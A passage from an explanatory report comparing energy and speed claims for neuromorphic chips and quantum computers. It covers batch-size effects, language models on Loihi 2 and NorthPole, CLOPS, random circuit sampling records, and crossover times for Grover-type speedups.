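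Most networks that have run on neuromorphic chips are smaller still. Chen and colleagues list examples with 960 to 164,000 weights on Loihi, SpiNNaker2 and other chips. They put a network with 12 million weights on Darwin3, the chip type used in Darwin Monkey. Their method sends each 8-bit number as a series of up to eight spikes, one for each bit that is 1, so the spiking network gives the same answers as the quantized original apart from small rounding effects.

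The Darwin3 network classified 53.6% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. The same method reached about 70% in software with a larger network, which the team had to shrink to fit the hardware. The energy saving Chen and colleagues report over a quantized network again comes from multiplying operation counts by the 45-nanometre constants.

Yik and colleagues designed NeuroBench partly to make such comparisons fairer. One part counts a network's operations independently of any chip, and another compares complete systems by their measured accuracy, speed and energy. The benchmark's first hardware results cover recognising everyday sound environments and solving an optimisation problem, but not large language models.

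### Why it matters how many inputs arrive at once

Processing inputs in batches saves a GPU energy as well as time, because all the inputs share the cost of fetching each weight. Suppose that fetching an 8-bit weight takes 25 pJ and using it in a MAC takes 0.23 pJ, as in the figures above. With one input, almost all the energy goes on fetching. With 64, each input's share of the fetch is only 0.4 pJ. A neuromorphic chip that uses 23.6 pJ per synaptic operation and skips nine-tenths of the operations averages 2.4 pJ per connection, however many inputs there are:

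| Inputs processed together | Dense processor, per connection and input | Neuromorphic chip, per connection and input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2 pJ | 2.4 pJ |
| 8 | 3.4 pJ | 2.4 pJ |
| 64 | 0.6 pJ | 2.4 pJ |
| 256 | 0.3 pJ | 2.4 pJ |

In this example, the neuromorphic chip uses a tenth of the energy for a single input but about four times as much for a batch of 64. The crossover at about 12 inputs is only an illustration, because the constants come from different kinds of chips. A GPU's main memory also uses more energy per bit than a cache, which would move the crossover to larger batches.

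Batches help a neuromorphic chip much less because different inputs make different neurons fire. If each input uses a random tenth of the weights, a batch of 64 inputs uses about 99.9% of them, so skipping the unused ones no longer saves much memory access. Each neuron must also keep a separate running total for every input in the batch.

Meyer and colleagues at Intel showed the effect on real hardware in *A Diagonal Structured State Space Model on Loihi 2 for Efficient Streaming Sequence Processing* (2024). They ran a small sequence-processing network on Loihi 2 and on a Jetson Orin Nano, a low-power Nvidia computer with a GPU. When the data arrived one element at a time, Loihi 2 used one-thousandth as much energy as the Jetson running a step-by-step version of the network. When whole sequences were available in advance and the Jetson could process them in batches, the Jetson did better.

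A robot, a hearing aid or a security camera has to respond to each input as it arrives, so it can't wait to fill a batch. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, expects neuromorphic chips to take on jobs like these alongside GPUs instead of replacing them. A data centre that serves a chatbot to thousands of people can process many requests together, which suits GPUs.

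### Language models

Three projects have applied neuromorphic ideas to language models. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu et al., 2025) adapts a model that avoids large matrix multiplications. *Breakthrough Low-Latency, High-Energy-Efficiency LLM Inference Performance Using NorthPole* (Appuswamy et al., 2024) describes how IBM researchers spread a model over 16 of the company's NorthPole chips. *SpikingBrain Technical Report* (Pan et al., 2025) converts conventional models into spiking ones.

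| | Loihi 2 | NorthPole | SpikingBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 370 million | 3 billion | 7 billion and 76 billion |
| Compared with | Transformers on a low-power GPU | A range of data-centre GPUs | Conventional arithmetic |
| Texts processed at once | 1 | Up to about 28 | Does not apply |
| Energy result | Half as much | 72.7 times more tokens per joule | 97.7% less than 16-bit MACs |
| Basis | Preliminary results | Power of the 16 cards | Operation count |

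The Loihi 2 model also produced text up to three times as fast as the transformers it was compared with. In a GPU test, quantizing the model for the chip did not reduce its accuracy. But some of the energy saving may come from the model's design instead of the chip, since the comparison was with transformers. The model is also small; GPT-3 has over 470 times as many weights.

NorthPole is neuromorphic only in the broad sense. It doesn't use spikes, but it keeps all its memory on the chip, next to the circuits that compute. The 16 cards produced 28,356 tokens per second on 672 watts, or about 24 mJ per token, not counting the rest of the server. Each user received a new token in under a millisecond, so the system was serving at most about 28 users at once.

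IBM's factor of 72.7 applies at the lowest latency the GPUs could reach. A GPU reaches its lowest latency by processing few inputs together, but it then wastes the most energy on fetching weights. The comparison is fair for someone who needs answers that fast, but a GPU serving large batches would use less energy per token. NorthPole was at a disadvantage because its 12-nanometre process is older than the GPUs' process.

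NorthPole's efficiency depends on fitting the whole model into on-chip memory. Each chip holds 224 megabytes. A model with 70 billion weights would take up 35 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so it would need at least 157 chips, plus more to hold the text being processed. A GPU can store far more because its main memory is on separate chips, but it uses extra energy every time it fetches a weight from them.

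SpikingBrain shows that spiking models can be large, but it doesn't measure a neuromorphic chip. Its 97.7% energy saving is a calculation that uses the 45-nanometre constants to compare the average energy of its additions with that of 16-bit MACs. Against 8-bit MACs, the saving is 85.2%. The smaller model kept roughly nine-tenths of the benchmark performance of the conventional model it came from. SpikingBrain's best-known speed result, a more than 100-fold faster start on texts of 4 million tokens, was measured on GPUs and came from a form of attention that needs less computation, not from spikes.

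### The chip "478 times faster" than a GPU

*Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, July 2026) reported that a chip was 50 to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) made a broader claim in its title. The paper in *Science*, *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), describes a narrower result, in which the chip reconstructed surfaces, in this case the folded surface of the brain. The chip did not run a language model or imitate a person's thinking.

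The method combines a neural network with equations that describe gradual change. A solver follows the equations in small steps and has to keep adjusting the step size, because large steps make the result unstable and small ones take too long. *较GPU提速高达478.18倍，首款毫秒级神经动力学芯片问世* (刁, 2026) explains that the chip stores numbers as the electrical conductance of its memory cells, which drifts predictably after the cells are set. The designers use this drift to search for a good step size inside the memory, and the same kind of memory performs the network's matrix multiplications. GPUs are poorly suited to this work because each step depends on the one before.

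One iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds. The speed advantage over the A100 is based on "hardware measurements and simulations", so it doesn't come entirely from timing a finished machine. The comparison covers delay, not energy. The paper's abstract reports a 12-fold to 25-fold reduction in power, but only compared with other specialised hardware for the same kind of problem.

### Training

No neuromorphic system appears to have trained a large model. Pan and colleagues trained SpikingBrain on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. Chen and colleagues used eight Nvidia gaming cards for their networks, and Shen and colleagues used A100s.

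Spikes make training harder. The standard method calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the network's error. But a spike either happens or doesn't, so a tiny change usually has no effect and occasionally has a sudden one. The usual tools are therefore insufficient on their own, according to *Sustainable AI* (Fono, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Developers commonly replace the sudden jump with a smooth curve when they calculate the adjustments to the weights. They must also track every neuron through every time step, which Chen and colleagues say makes training a spiking network considerably slower and more expensive than training an ordinary one.

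The hardware also makes training difficult. The usual training method stores every layer's output until it has calculated how to adjust the network, which takes more memory than neuromorphic chips have. It also makes many small changes to the weights, but a chip such as the AKD1000 mostly stores weights in 4 bits, which can represent only 16 values. The AKD1000 can learn from a few examples, for instance to adapt to a new user, but only by adjusting a small network that has already been trained conventionally.

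## What do the speed claims for quantum computers measure?

Companies and engineers report the speed of quantum computers in several ways, which are easy to confuse and can't be converted into FLOP/s. Some figures count the circuits or layers of gates that a machine runs per second. Others compare its running time with the time an ordinary ("classical") computer would need for the same task, and these comparisons produce the ratios of billions or more in news reports. Still others give the times for the steps of error correction, which long computations will require.

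### Circuit layers per second

*Scale, Quality, and Speed* (Wack, Paik and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLOPS, IBM's speed measure. CLOPS is based on quantum volume, which measures the largest circuit with equal numbers of qubits and layers that a machine can run reliably. A machine whose largest such circuit has five qubits and five layers has a quantum volume of 2⁵, or 32. Each layer pairs up the qubits at random and applies a two-qubit gate to each pair.

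The benchmark consists of 100 of these circuits. The machine runs each circuit with 10 different gate settings, 100 times per setting, and the score is the number of layers divided by the total time. For a machine with a quantum volume of 32, the calculation is:

```
CLOPS = (100 circuits × 10 settings × 100 runs × 5 layers) / seconds taken
      = 500,000 / seconds taken
```

Each new setting depends on the results of the previous one, so the machine has to return those results before it can continue. This imitates programs in which a classical computer keeps adjusting the circuit. The team tested three machines with the same quantum volume:

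| Machine | Qubits | Running circuits | Waiting between runs | Compiling and moving data | CLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ibmq_bogota | 5 | 2.5 s | 25.0 s | 324.7 s | 1,419 |
| ibmq_toronto | 27 | 2.4 s | 25.0 s | 498.4 s | 951 |
| ibmq_brooklyn | 65 | 2.0 s | 25.0 s | 636.6 s | 753 |

In 2021, CLOPS (circuit layer operations per second) mostly measured the classical equipment around the quantum chip. The quantum circuits took up less than 1% of the benchmark's running time. The 65-qubit machine ran them fastest but got the lowest score, because its control electronics took longer to load.

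In 2023, IBM's *Updating how we measure quantum quality and speed* redefined a layer as a set of gates that the chip can run at the same time. Previously, a layer consisted of gates between random pairs of qubits. On most IBM chips, a qubit can interact only with its neighbours, so a gate between two distant qubits requires extra gates to bring them together. One layer under the old definition could take many steps, and may now count as several layers.

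Quantum Benchmark Zoo's *Circuit Layer Operations Per Second (CLOPS) benchmark* reports that the new definition gives higher scores on the same hardware. It lists the machine ibm_fez at 2,400 CLOPS under the 2021 definition and 195,000 under the 2023 one, both in February 2025.

Wack formalised the current version in 2026 and warns against plotting old and new scores on the same axis. The standard circuit now has 100 qubits and 100 layers, and the machine runs it 100 times for each setting. The settings no longer depend on earlier results, so circuits can run continuously. Timing starts only when the first results arrive.

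Scores measured in this newer way rose from 950 in June 2022 to 250,000 in March 2025. Wack attributes about a factor of 4 to hardware and 60 to software, with most of the software gain coming from IBM's system no longer recompiling a circuit every time its settings changed. A physics simulation that IBM used as a fixed test ran only about 75 times faster over the same period, because CLOPS does not measure some of the simulation's classical processing.

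### Why a newer chip scored lower

IBM also publishes the maximum number of circuits that each machine can run per second. The last column of this table divides the CLOPS score by 100 to give the number of 100-layer runs per second:

| Processor | Machine | Maximum circuits per second | CLOPS | 100-layer runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron r3 | ibm_boston | 3,800 | 340,000 | 3,400 |
| Nighthawk r1 | ibm_miami | 250 | 24,000 | 240 |
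| Nighthawk r2 | ibm_phoenix | 109,700 | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |

Nighthawk is a newer design than Heron, with more connections between qubits, but its first version scored 14 times lower. At 250 circuits per second, each run takes 4 milliseconds. The gates probably take up little of that time, since Wack puts the gate time for IBM's test simulation at about 12 microseconds on earlier hardware. Most of the rest is likely spent waiting for the qubits to return to 0.

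Nighthawk r2 shortens that wait. IBM connected each of the chip's 120 programmable qubits to a cold environment through a switchable coupler. Switching the coupler on drains the qubit's energy in about 25 nanoseconds, whereas a qubit left alone takes about 200 microseconds to lose its energy. The pause between runs can then be as short as one microsecond.

The company advertises the result as more than 100,000 circuits per second, or up to 25 times Heron's throughput. But "maximum circuits per second" is the rate for a nearly empty circuit, with one simple gate on each qubit followed by a measurement. On 100-layer circuits, Nighthawk r2's throughput is about six times Heron's, because a faster reset doesn't speed up the gates. IBM reports a 12-fold gain on one simulation of neutron scattering. IBM's *How to measure the performance of a quantum computer* (2026) still favors maximum circuits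 per second over CLOPS for comparing machines, because outsiders can rarely work out CLOPS from published specifications.

### From layers to gates

Multiplying a CLOPS score by the number of gates in each layer gives gates per second. The benchmark arranges its 100 qubits in a chain. One layer applies two-qubit gates to 50 neighbouring pairs, and the next applies them to the 49 pairs in between, an average of 49.5 gates per layer. Heron runs 340,000 layers per second, or about 17 million two-qubit gates. Each layer also applies a single-qubit gate to every qubit, which adds 34 million gates per second.

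These gates have no fixed equivalent in FLOP. A 100-qubit state has about 10³⁰ amplitudes, and a classical computer that stored them all would have to update them at every gate. On that basis, 17 million gates per second would be equivalent to more than 10³⁷ FLOP/s.

But some circuits are easy to simulate without storing the amplitudes. Clifford gates include the Hadamard gate and the standard two-qubit gates on IBM's machines. If a circuit uses only Clifford gates, a classical computer can describe the state of 100 qubits with a small table of bits and update it with a few hundred simple operations per gate. Wack's benchmark allows circuits of this kind, so a quantum computer could get its full CLOPS score by running a circuit that a laptop could simulate.

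The amount of output doesn't give an exchange rate either. Each run yields 100 bits, so Heron produces about 340,000 bits per second on the benchmark, no matter how hard the circuit would be to simulate.

Most of those runs also contain errors, and CLOPS doesn't test whether their answers are right. On ibm_boston, a two-qubit gate fails about 0.27% of the time when gates run together in layers. A 100-layer run has 4,950 such gates, so it has about 13 errors on average. About one run in 600,000 has no errors, or one every three minutes. Users can apply statistical corrections to estimate averages from faulty runs, but this takes many more runs.

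### Random circuit sampling

Claims about classical running times avoid the problem of converting gates into FLOP. The experimenters choose a task, time the quantum computer on it, and estimate how long a classical computer would take. The best-known task is random circuit sampling, which works as follows:

1. Researchers generate a circuit in which layers of randomly chosen single-qubit gates alternate with layers of two-qubit gates between neighbours.
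2. The machine sets every qubit to 0, runs the circuit and measures all the qubits, which gives a string of bits.
3. It repeats this many times with the same circuit. Amplitudes reinforce each other for some strings and cancel for others, so some strings come up more often.
4. A classical computer calculates how probable each observed string would be on a perfect machine, and the researchers turn the average into a score.

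The score is called linear cross-entropy, or XEB. For *n* qubits, it is 2ⁿ times the average ideal probability of the observed strings, minus 1. Suppose a two-qubit circuit should produce its four strings with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. A perfect machine's strings have an average ideal probability of 0.365, so it scores 4 × 0.365 − 1 = 0.46. A machine that outputs strings uniformly at random averages 0.25 and scores 0. For large random circuits, a perfect machine scores about 1.

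The task was designed to be hard for classical computers, and the strings have little use in themselves. They are also hard to check, because step 4 requires a classical computer to simulate the circuit. If none can, researchers have to extrapolate the score from easier circuits.

### How Sycamore lost its lead

In 2019, Google claimed that its 53-qubit Sycamore processor had outperformed every classical computer at random circuit sampling. Sycamore produced a million strings in about 200 seconds. Google estimated that a classical system with a million processor cores would need 10,000 years (Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026, *Quantum Advantage*). That estimate is about 1.6 billion times Sycamore's time.

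Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, point out that the 10,000 years applied to one particular algorithm and was never a lower bound. Better methods soon reduced it:

| Classical estimate or run | Time | Ratio to Sycamore's 200 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Google's estimate, 2019 | 10,000 years | 1.6 billion |
| Estimate for a supercomputer, soon afterwards | 2.5 days | 1,100 |
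| Run on 512 GPUs, two years later | 15 hours | 270 |
| Run on 1,432 GPUs, 2024 | 29 seconds per million strings | 0.14 |

Sycamore's time didn't change. The ratio fell by a factor of about 10 billion because other people found better ways to do the classical calculation and used more GPUs.

Most of these methods use tensor networks to avoid storing all 2⁵³ amplitudes of Sycamore's state, which would take about 72 petabytes at eight bytes each. A tensor network represents each gate as a small table of numbers, and the simulation combines these tables. Combining them in a good order keeps the intermediate results manageable and can greatly reduce the computation.

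Sycamore's errors also made the classical task easier, because a program only had to match Sycamore's XEB score of about 0.002. A machine would get that score if about one string in 450 came from a perfect machine and the rest were random. The team with 512 GPUs cut eight links in its tensor network. Each cut made the calculation easier but halved the accuracy, which left a score of about 0.004, still better than Sycamore's.

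### Two ratios for one chip

In December 2024 Google announced that Willow, its 105-qubit successor to Sycamore, had taken under five minutes to sample a random circuit that would take a leading supercomputer 10²⁵ years, about 10³⁰ times as long. Like the 10,000-year figure for Sycamore, the 10²⁵ years is an estimate based on known methods. The physicist John Preskill notes in *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (Quantum Frontiers, 2025) that nobody can efficiently check the accuracy of random sampling when the circuits are this hard.

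Google's Quantum Echoes experiment, announced in 2025, addresses the checking problem by measuring a single number instead of collecting random strings. The Willow chip runs a circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, and runs the circuit backwards. Without the disturbance, the backward run would exactly undo the forward run. The disturbance spreads to other qubits, and measuring one of them over many repetitions gives an average that depends on the details of the circuit. The hardest version repeats the forward and backward runs before measuring, which makes the average harder to calculate. Another good enough quantum computer could check the average by running the same circuit.

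Willow took 2.1 hours per 65-qubit circuit. Google estimated that Frontier, a supercomputer that runs at about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, would take 3.2 years, or about 13,000 times as long.

Willow's speed ratio to a supercomputer is therefore 10³⁰ on one task and 13,000 on another. Each ratio measures its speed on that task only. Multiplying them by the supercomputer's 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to get a general speed would rate the same chip at both 10⁴⁸ and 10²² FLOP/s. On most everyday tasks, such as adding up a column of figures, Willow would be far slower than a phone.

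The 13,000-fold ratio has held up better than Sycamore's so far. A classical approximation reproduced the simpler version of the experiment, which uses a single forward and backward run, on up to 40 qubits, and Google's researchers expect it to work on 95 with realistic resources. They found no feasible method for the harder version on 65 qubits.

*Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues, 2026) tests another candidate method for simulating the experiment. This kind of tensor network compresses the quantum state, and other researchers had used it to match a 127-qubit IBM experiment and parts of a D-Wave experiment. The qubits in Quantum Echoes are so entangled, or dependent on one another, that the method was already inaccurate on two 23-qubit circuits. All the paper's authors are affiliated with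 Google, so the company is defending its own claim.

*The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) gives independent but more general support. It finds strong evidence that measurements of this type are usually hard for classical computers under the right conditions. The newer *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC⁽¹⁾ in 1D* (2026) covers the simpler measurement on a single line of qubits. It doesn't overturn the 13,000-fold claim, which concerns the harder measurement on Willow's two-dimensional grid of qubits.

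### IBM's checkable circuits

IBM and the University of Chicago tried to design a sampling task that is hard for classical computers but whose results can be checked. In July, IBM (2026) announced a computation that took about 15 minutes and that it said would take "infeasible amounts of time" with leading classical methods. By November, researchers using classical computers had matched the published experiments.

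The experiment starts with a circuit made only of Clifford gates, so the team can measure how accurately the machine runs it. Extra qubits check for errors during each run, and the team discards any run in which they detect one. The team then inserts T gates, which are not Clifford gates, to make the circuit hard to simulate. It places them only where they don't disturb the checks, so the accuracy measured earlier is still a lower bound.

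The first version of IBM's experiment had 70 qubits in a line and 468 T gates. Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 published strings in 37.3 minutes on 256 GPUs. Their simulation worked along the line of qubits from one end to the other, rather than forward in time through the circuit as most simulations do. This kept the largest intermediate table to 2³⁵ entries, compared with 2⁴³ from the best unrestricted search IBM had reported. They estimated that the same GPUs could produce strings of the same quality as IBM's in 10.6 minutes, while the quantum computer took 16.1 minutes.

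IBM's team responded by joining the ends of the line to form a ring. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) describe the revised version in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*. They used 64 qubits and 314 T gates and collected 1,389 strings in 14.5 minutes. Manabe and his co-authors, who had joined the IBM paper by then, judged this circuit beyond the practical reach of their exact method.

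Qiu and colleagues matched it with a different method on one computer with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. They also matched an earlier 70-qubit IBM experiment that had no T gates inside the circuit and got its difficulty from an unusual final measurement:

| Experiment | | Quantum computer | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 qubits, no T gates | Time for 1,726 strings | 1,950 s | 1,265 s |
| | XEB score | 0.47 | 1.03 over two batches |
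| 64 qubits, 314 T gates | Time for 1,389 strings | 870 s | 864 s |
| | XEB score | 0.39 | 1.01 |

IBM's team had estimated that the 70-qubit experiment would take a classical computer up to 10²⁵ seconds, or 5 × 10²¹ times as long as the quantum run. The GPUs took about two-thirds as long as the quantum computer and produced better samples.

The strong entanglement that had led to the high estimate also made the 70-qubit circuit easy to simulate. Half of the measured bits behave exactly like coin flips, so a program can choose them at random and calculate only the other 35, which takes 2³⁵ amplitudes instead of 2⁷⁰.

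The ring circuit's checks made it easier to simulate. They covered the early part of the circuit so thoroughly that they left almost no room there for T gates. Only one of the circuit's 314 T gates is in the first 50 of its 73 layers, and T gates near the end add little to the computation a simulation needs. Qiu and colleagues don't think checkable circuits must always be easy to simulate, and they suggest changes to the design.

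A somewhat larger experiment could put the quantum computer ahead again. Qiu's method for circuits without T gates needs 256 gigabytes of memory for 70 qubits, 8 terabytes for 80 and 256 terabytes for 90, so it becomes impractical for GPU clusters between 80 and 90 qubits. Faster quantum hardware would help too. IBM reports that Nighthawk r2 runs circuits of this general kind up to 10 times faster than before. But a ratio of running times always depends on how much classical hardware is used. Qiu's running time falls in proportion to the number of GPUs, so matching a tenfold faster quantum run would take about 80 GPUs instead of eight.

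In July 2026, IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* presented two other claims, from groups that include the companies Qedma and Algorithmiq, and pointed to a public tracker where anyone can submit a competing classical result. In September, *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer* (Starr, 2026) reported on a 19-second quantum computation that might take a supercomputer a century. The quantum computer would then be about 170 million times faster, again for one task and compared with the classical methods known at the time.

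### Speed with error correction

In its July announcement, IBM described its experiment as using "a new error correction method to encode 70 logical qubits". Martiel and colleagues call the method error detection. It discards faulty runs instead of repairing them, which reduced the rate of usable samples 990-fold. The machine has to discard more runs as circuits get longer, so the team acknowledges that detection alone can't keep working.

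The ring experiment ran on ibm_boston, which performs about 17 million two-qubit gates per second in the CLOPS benchmark. The experiment kept only the runs that passed every check, which came to 1.6 per second. Each had 2,336 two-qubit gates in its main circuit, so the kept runs contained about 3,700 gates per second, roughly 4,500 times fewer than in the benchmark. Even these runs had a guaranteed accuracy (fidelity) of only 0.349 on a scale from 0 to 1.

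A machine with full error correction would keep all its runs and repair errors along the way. Its speed would depend largely on how long each round of checks takes. Preskill gives about a microsecond for some solid-state machines, which include IBM's and Google's superconducting chips, and about a millisecond for machines that use individual atoms as qubits. If a logical gate took 20 rounds, a logical qubit could go through 50,000 gates per second on the faster machines and 50 on the slower ones. The real gap may be smaller, because atoms can be moved next to each other during a computation, which reduces the number of rounds some gates need.

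Most published figures for error correction describe only part of this process. IBM's figure of under 480 nanoseconds, for example, is the time to decode errors, not to complete a logical gate. IBM's public table of scores covers only physical circuits.

The speed of error-corrected machines also has no settled unit. Wack expects future versions of CLOPS to count rounds of error checks per second at first, and layers of logical gates per second once the technology matures. He also expects T gates to be a bottleneck, because error-corrected machines usually have to prepare special quantum states for them. A machine's rate of logical gates could then depend heavily on the share of T gates in the program.

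Preskill wrote in December 2025 that quantum computers could then run circuits with thousands of two-qubit gates, but that a wide range of scientific and commercial uses would need billions or trillions. At 50,000 logical gates per second, run one after another, a billion gates would take about five and a half hours and a trillion nearly eight months. Running many gates in parallel would shorten these times. IBM aims to deliver a large error-corrected machine by 2029.

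## How large must a quantum speedup be to beat an ordinary chip?

Even a large error-corrected quantum computer would perform each operation far more slowly than an ordinary chip, so it can finish first only if its algorithm needs far fewer operations. The slowdown factor is how many times more operations per second the ordinary chip performs. An algorithm's saving usually grows with the size of the problem, so the quantum computer may become the faster machine once the problem is large enough. The crossover time is how long the computation takes at the problem size where both machines finish together. A speedup could be useful if its crossover time is a few hours, but not if it is centuries.

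### Grover's search

Many proposed uses of quantum computers rely on Grover's algorithm, which looks for an input that makes a function return "yes", such as the password that opens a file. If one input out of *N* works and there are no clues, an ordinary computer has to call the function about *N*/2 times on average. Grover's algorithm needs only about 0.8 × √*N* calls:

1. Put the qubits into an equal combination of all *N* inputs.
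2. Call the function on the combination in a way that flips the sign of the amplitude of the input that works.
3. Reflect every amplitude about the average of all the amplitudes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then measure.

With four inputs, each amplitude starts at ½. The function call changes them to ½, ½, ½ and −½, which average ¼. Reflecting about ¼ turns each ½ into 0 and the −½ into 1, so a measurement gives the right input after a single call. With more inputs, each round adds at most about 2/√*N* to the right amplitude. A million inputs take about 785 rounds, and the algorithm has to stop there because further rounds would shrink the amplitude again.

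Microsoft's *Quantum speedups for unstructured problems* calls a speedup quadratic when a classical computer needs time *T*² to solve a problem that a quantum computer solves in time *T*. With a cubic or quartic speedup, the classical computer needs *T*³ or *T*⁴.

### A future quantum computer against one chip

In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) calculated whether a quadratic speedup is enough to beat an ordinary chip. Their hypothetical quantum computer has 10,000 logical qubits and takes 10 microseconds per logical gate. Multiplying two half-precision (16-bit) numbers takes at least 200 gates in a row, or 2 milliseconds. Each multiplier occupies about 474 logical qubits, most of them for preparing the special states that these gates consume. The machine therefore has room for 21 multipliers, which together perform 10,500 multiplications per second.

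By the same calculation, Nvidia's A100 performs 195 trillion multiplications per second. A purpose-built chip with as many transistors would hold about 387,000 arithmetic units and perform 550 trillion. The slowdown factor is about 19 billion against the A100 and 52 billion against the purpose-built chip.

Suppose that each function call needs just one multiplication, and that the quantum computer makes *X* calls where the purpose-built chip makes *X*². They finish together when:

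```
X / 10,500  =  X² / 550 trillion

X     =  550 trillion / 10,500      =  about 5 × 10¹⁰ calls
time  =  (5 × 10¹⁰ calls) / 10,500  =  about 5 million seconds, or two months
```

Against the A100, the crossover time is about three weeks. But useful functions need more than one multiplication. Extra multiplications make each call take longer without changing the number of calls at the crossover, so 100 per call would raise the two-month crossover time to 16 years. Hoefler and colleagues write that even one integer operation per call leads to a crossover of several months, but their rates for 32-bit integers give about ten years.

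They also calculated how complex a function can be if the crossover has to come within a million seconds, or roughly two weeks. The limit is 68 operations on single bits, such as AND. Adding two 8-bit numbers takes about 40. The limit of 68 requires the quantum computer to perform about 2.3 million such operations per second, which is the rate their method produces, but one of their tables lists only 235,000. At that lower rate, the function could not contain even one operation.

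Real functions can be thousands of times larger. Dallaire-Demers (2026), in *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining*, estimates that Bitcoin's mining function takes about 300,000 T gates, a resource-intensive kind, per round of Grover's algorithm. Bitcoin miners also race to finish a block about every ten minutes, and Grover's algorithm gains less speed than ordinary search does when the work is split across machines. A hundred ordinary chips that divide up a search finish 100 times sooner than one chip, but a hundred quantum computers finish only ten times sooner than one. Dallaire-Demers estimates that quantum mining at Bitcoin's January 2025 difficulty would require about 10²³ physical qubits and 10²⁵ watts.

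Most of Hoefler and colleagues' assumptions favour the quantum computer. They assume it can apply gates to all its qubits at once and connect any pair, which no known error-correction scheme allows without a large slowdown. Their calculation also doesn't count additions, and it compares the quantum computer with only one classical chip. If 1,000 purpose-built chips shared the search, the crossover time would rise from two months to 158 years.

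The comparison favours the classical chip by assuming that it can keep all its arithmetic units busy. If each step of the function depended on the previous one, the chip might perform only one operation per clock cycle, and the function could then contain several thousand 16-bit operations. Hoefler and colleagues consider this case extremely unrealistic. It matters little for a search anyway, because the chip can test many inputs at the same time.

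### What a larger speedup changes

For a speedup of degree *k* (2 for quadratic, 3 for cubic and so on), the crossover time depends on the number of operations per call, *M*, and on the average time per operation on the quantum computer, *t*q, and on the classical chip, *t*c:

```
crossover time  =  M × (tq^k / tc)^(1/(k−1))
```

The table applies this formula to the hypothetical quantum computer and the purpose-built chip:

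| Speedup | Calls at the crossover | Crossover time with one multiplication per call | Multiplications per call for a two-week crossover | Increase in crossover time if the classical side is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 5 × 10¹⁰ | Two months | 0.2 | 1,000-fold |
| Cubic | 230,000 | 22 seconds | 45,800 | 32-fold |
| Quartic | 3,700 | 0.4 seconds | 2.8 million | 10-fold |

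Hoefler and colleagues conclude that a practical advantage needs at least a cubic or quartic speedup. With a quadratic speedup, quantum gates ten times faster would cut the crossover time 100-fold, but the two-month crossover for a single multiplication already assumes hardware far beyond anything that exists.

The slowdown matters much less when the speedup is exponential. If a classical algorithm needs 2ⁿ steps and a quantum one needs *n*³, the quantum computer finishes first once *n* reaches about 61, even if each of its steps takes ten trillion times as long. Hoefler and colleagues therefore see the most promise in simulating molecules and materials, where quantum algorithms offer exponential speedups.

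### A slowdown factor of ten trillion

Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, use a slowdown factor of 10¹³, about 200 times larger than the 52 billion above. They divide it into three parts:

| Source of the slowdown | Factor |
|---|---|
| A quantum gate takes longer than a floating-point operation | 10³ |
| Error correction takes extra time | 10² |
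| A dollar buys more parallel operations on a GPU | 10⁸ |

The last part explains most of the difference, because Gundlach and colleagues compare how much computing a dollar buys, while Hoefler and colleagues compare one quantum computer with one chip. An Nvidia H100 GPU rents for $2 to $4 per hour, so a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ FLOP. IBM's 27-qubit Falcon processor cost $1.60 per second. If error correction adds a 100-fold overhead, a dollar buys about 10⁵ logical gates.

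Without the prices, the H100's 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is about 10¹⁰ times the Falcon's rate, close to Hoefler and colleagues' result. This agreement is partly a coincidence. Hoefler and colleagues' hypothetical computer performs about ten times as many gates per second as the Falcon would, but it needs 200 gates for one multiplication. Gundlach and colleagues count each gate as a floating-point operation, which favors the quantum computer. At 200 gates per multiplication, their slowdown factor would be about 2 × 10¹⁵.

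Their price for a logical gate is also hypothetical. Hoefler and colleagues' method uses about 1,900 physical qubits for each logical qubit, but the Falcon has only 27 physical qubits. Prices for small research machines may be a poor guide to what a logical gate will cost on a large one.

With a slowdown factor of 10¹³, Grover's algorithm is cheaper than a classical search only for more than 10²⁶ entries. If each call takes one gate, a search of that size would cost about $100 million on either machine. Gundlach and colleagues built on earlier work by Choi, Moses and Thompson. That paper, *The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare*, estimated a smaller gap of 10⁸ per dollar, largely because it assumed that a dollar buys only 10¹⁴ FLOP. Slowdown factors can differ by 100,000 times even when researchers use similar methods, so a factor means little without its unit and the prices it assumes.

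### A quartic speedup on 8-SAT

The strongest reply to these calculations is an algorithm with more than a quadratic speedup. *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (Omanakuttan, He and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by JPMorganChase researchers, estimates crossover times for random 8-SAT problems. Each problem asks for true or false values for *n* variables that satisfy a long list of conditions, called clauses. A clause specifies a value for each of eight variables and is satisfied when at least one of them has its specified value. The problems have 176 clauses per variable, so solutions are rare.

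The quantum algorithm starts with an equal combination of all assignments of values. Each layer adjusts the amplitudes according to how many clauses each assignment satisfies, then mixes them to favour assignments that satisfy more clauses. Adding layers makes a measurement more likely to give a solution. A generalised form of Grover's algorithm then increases that chance further.

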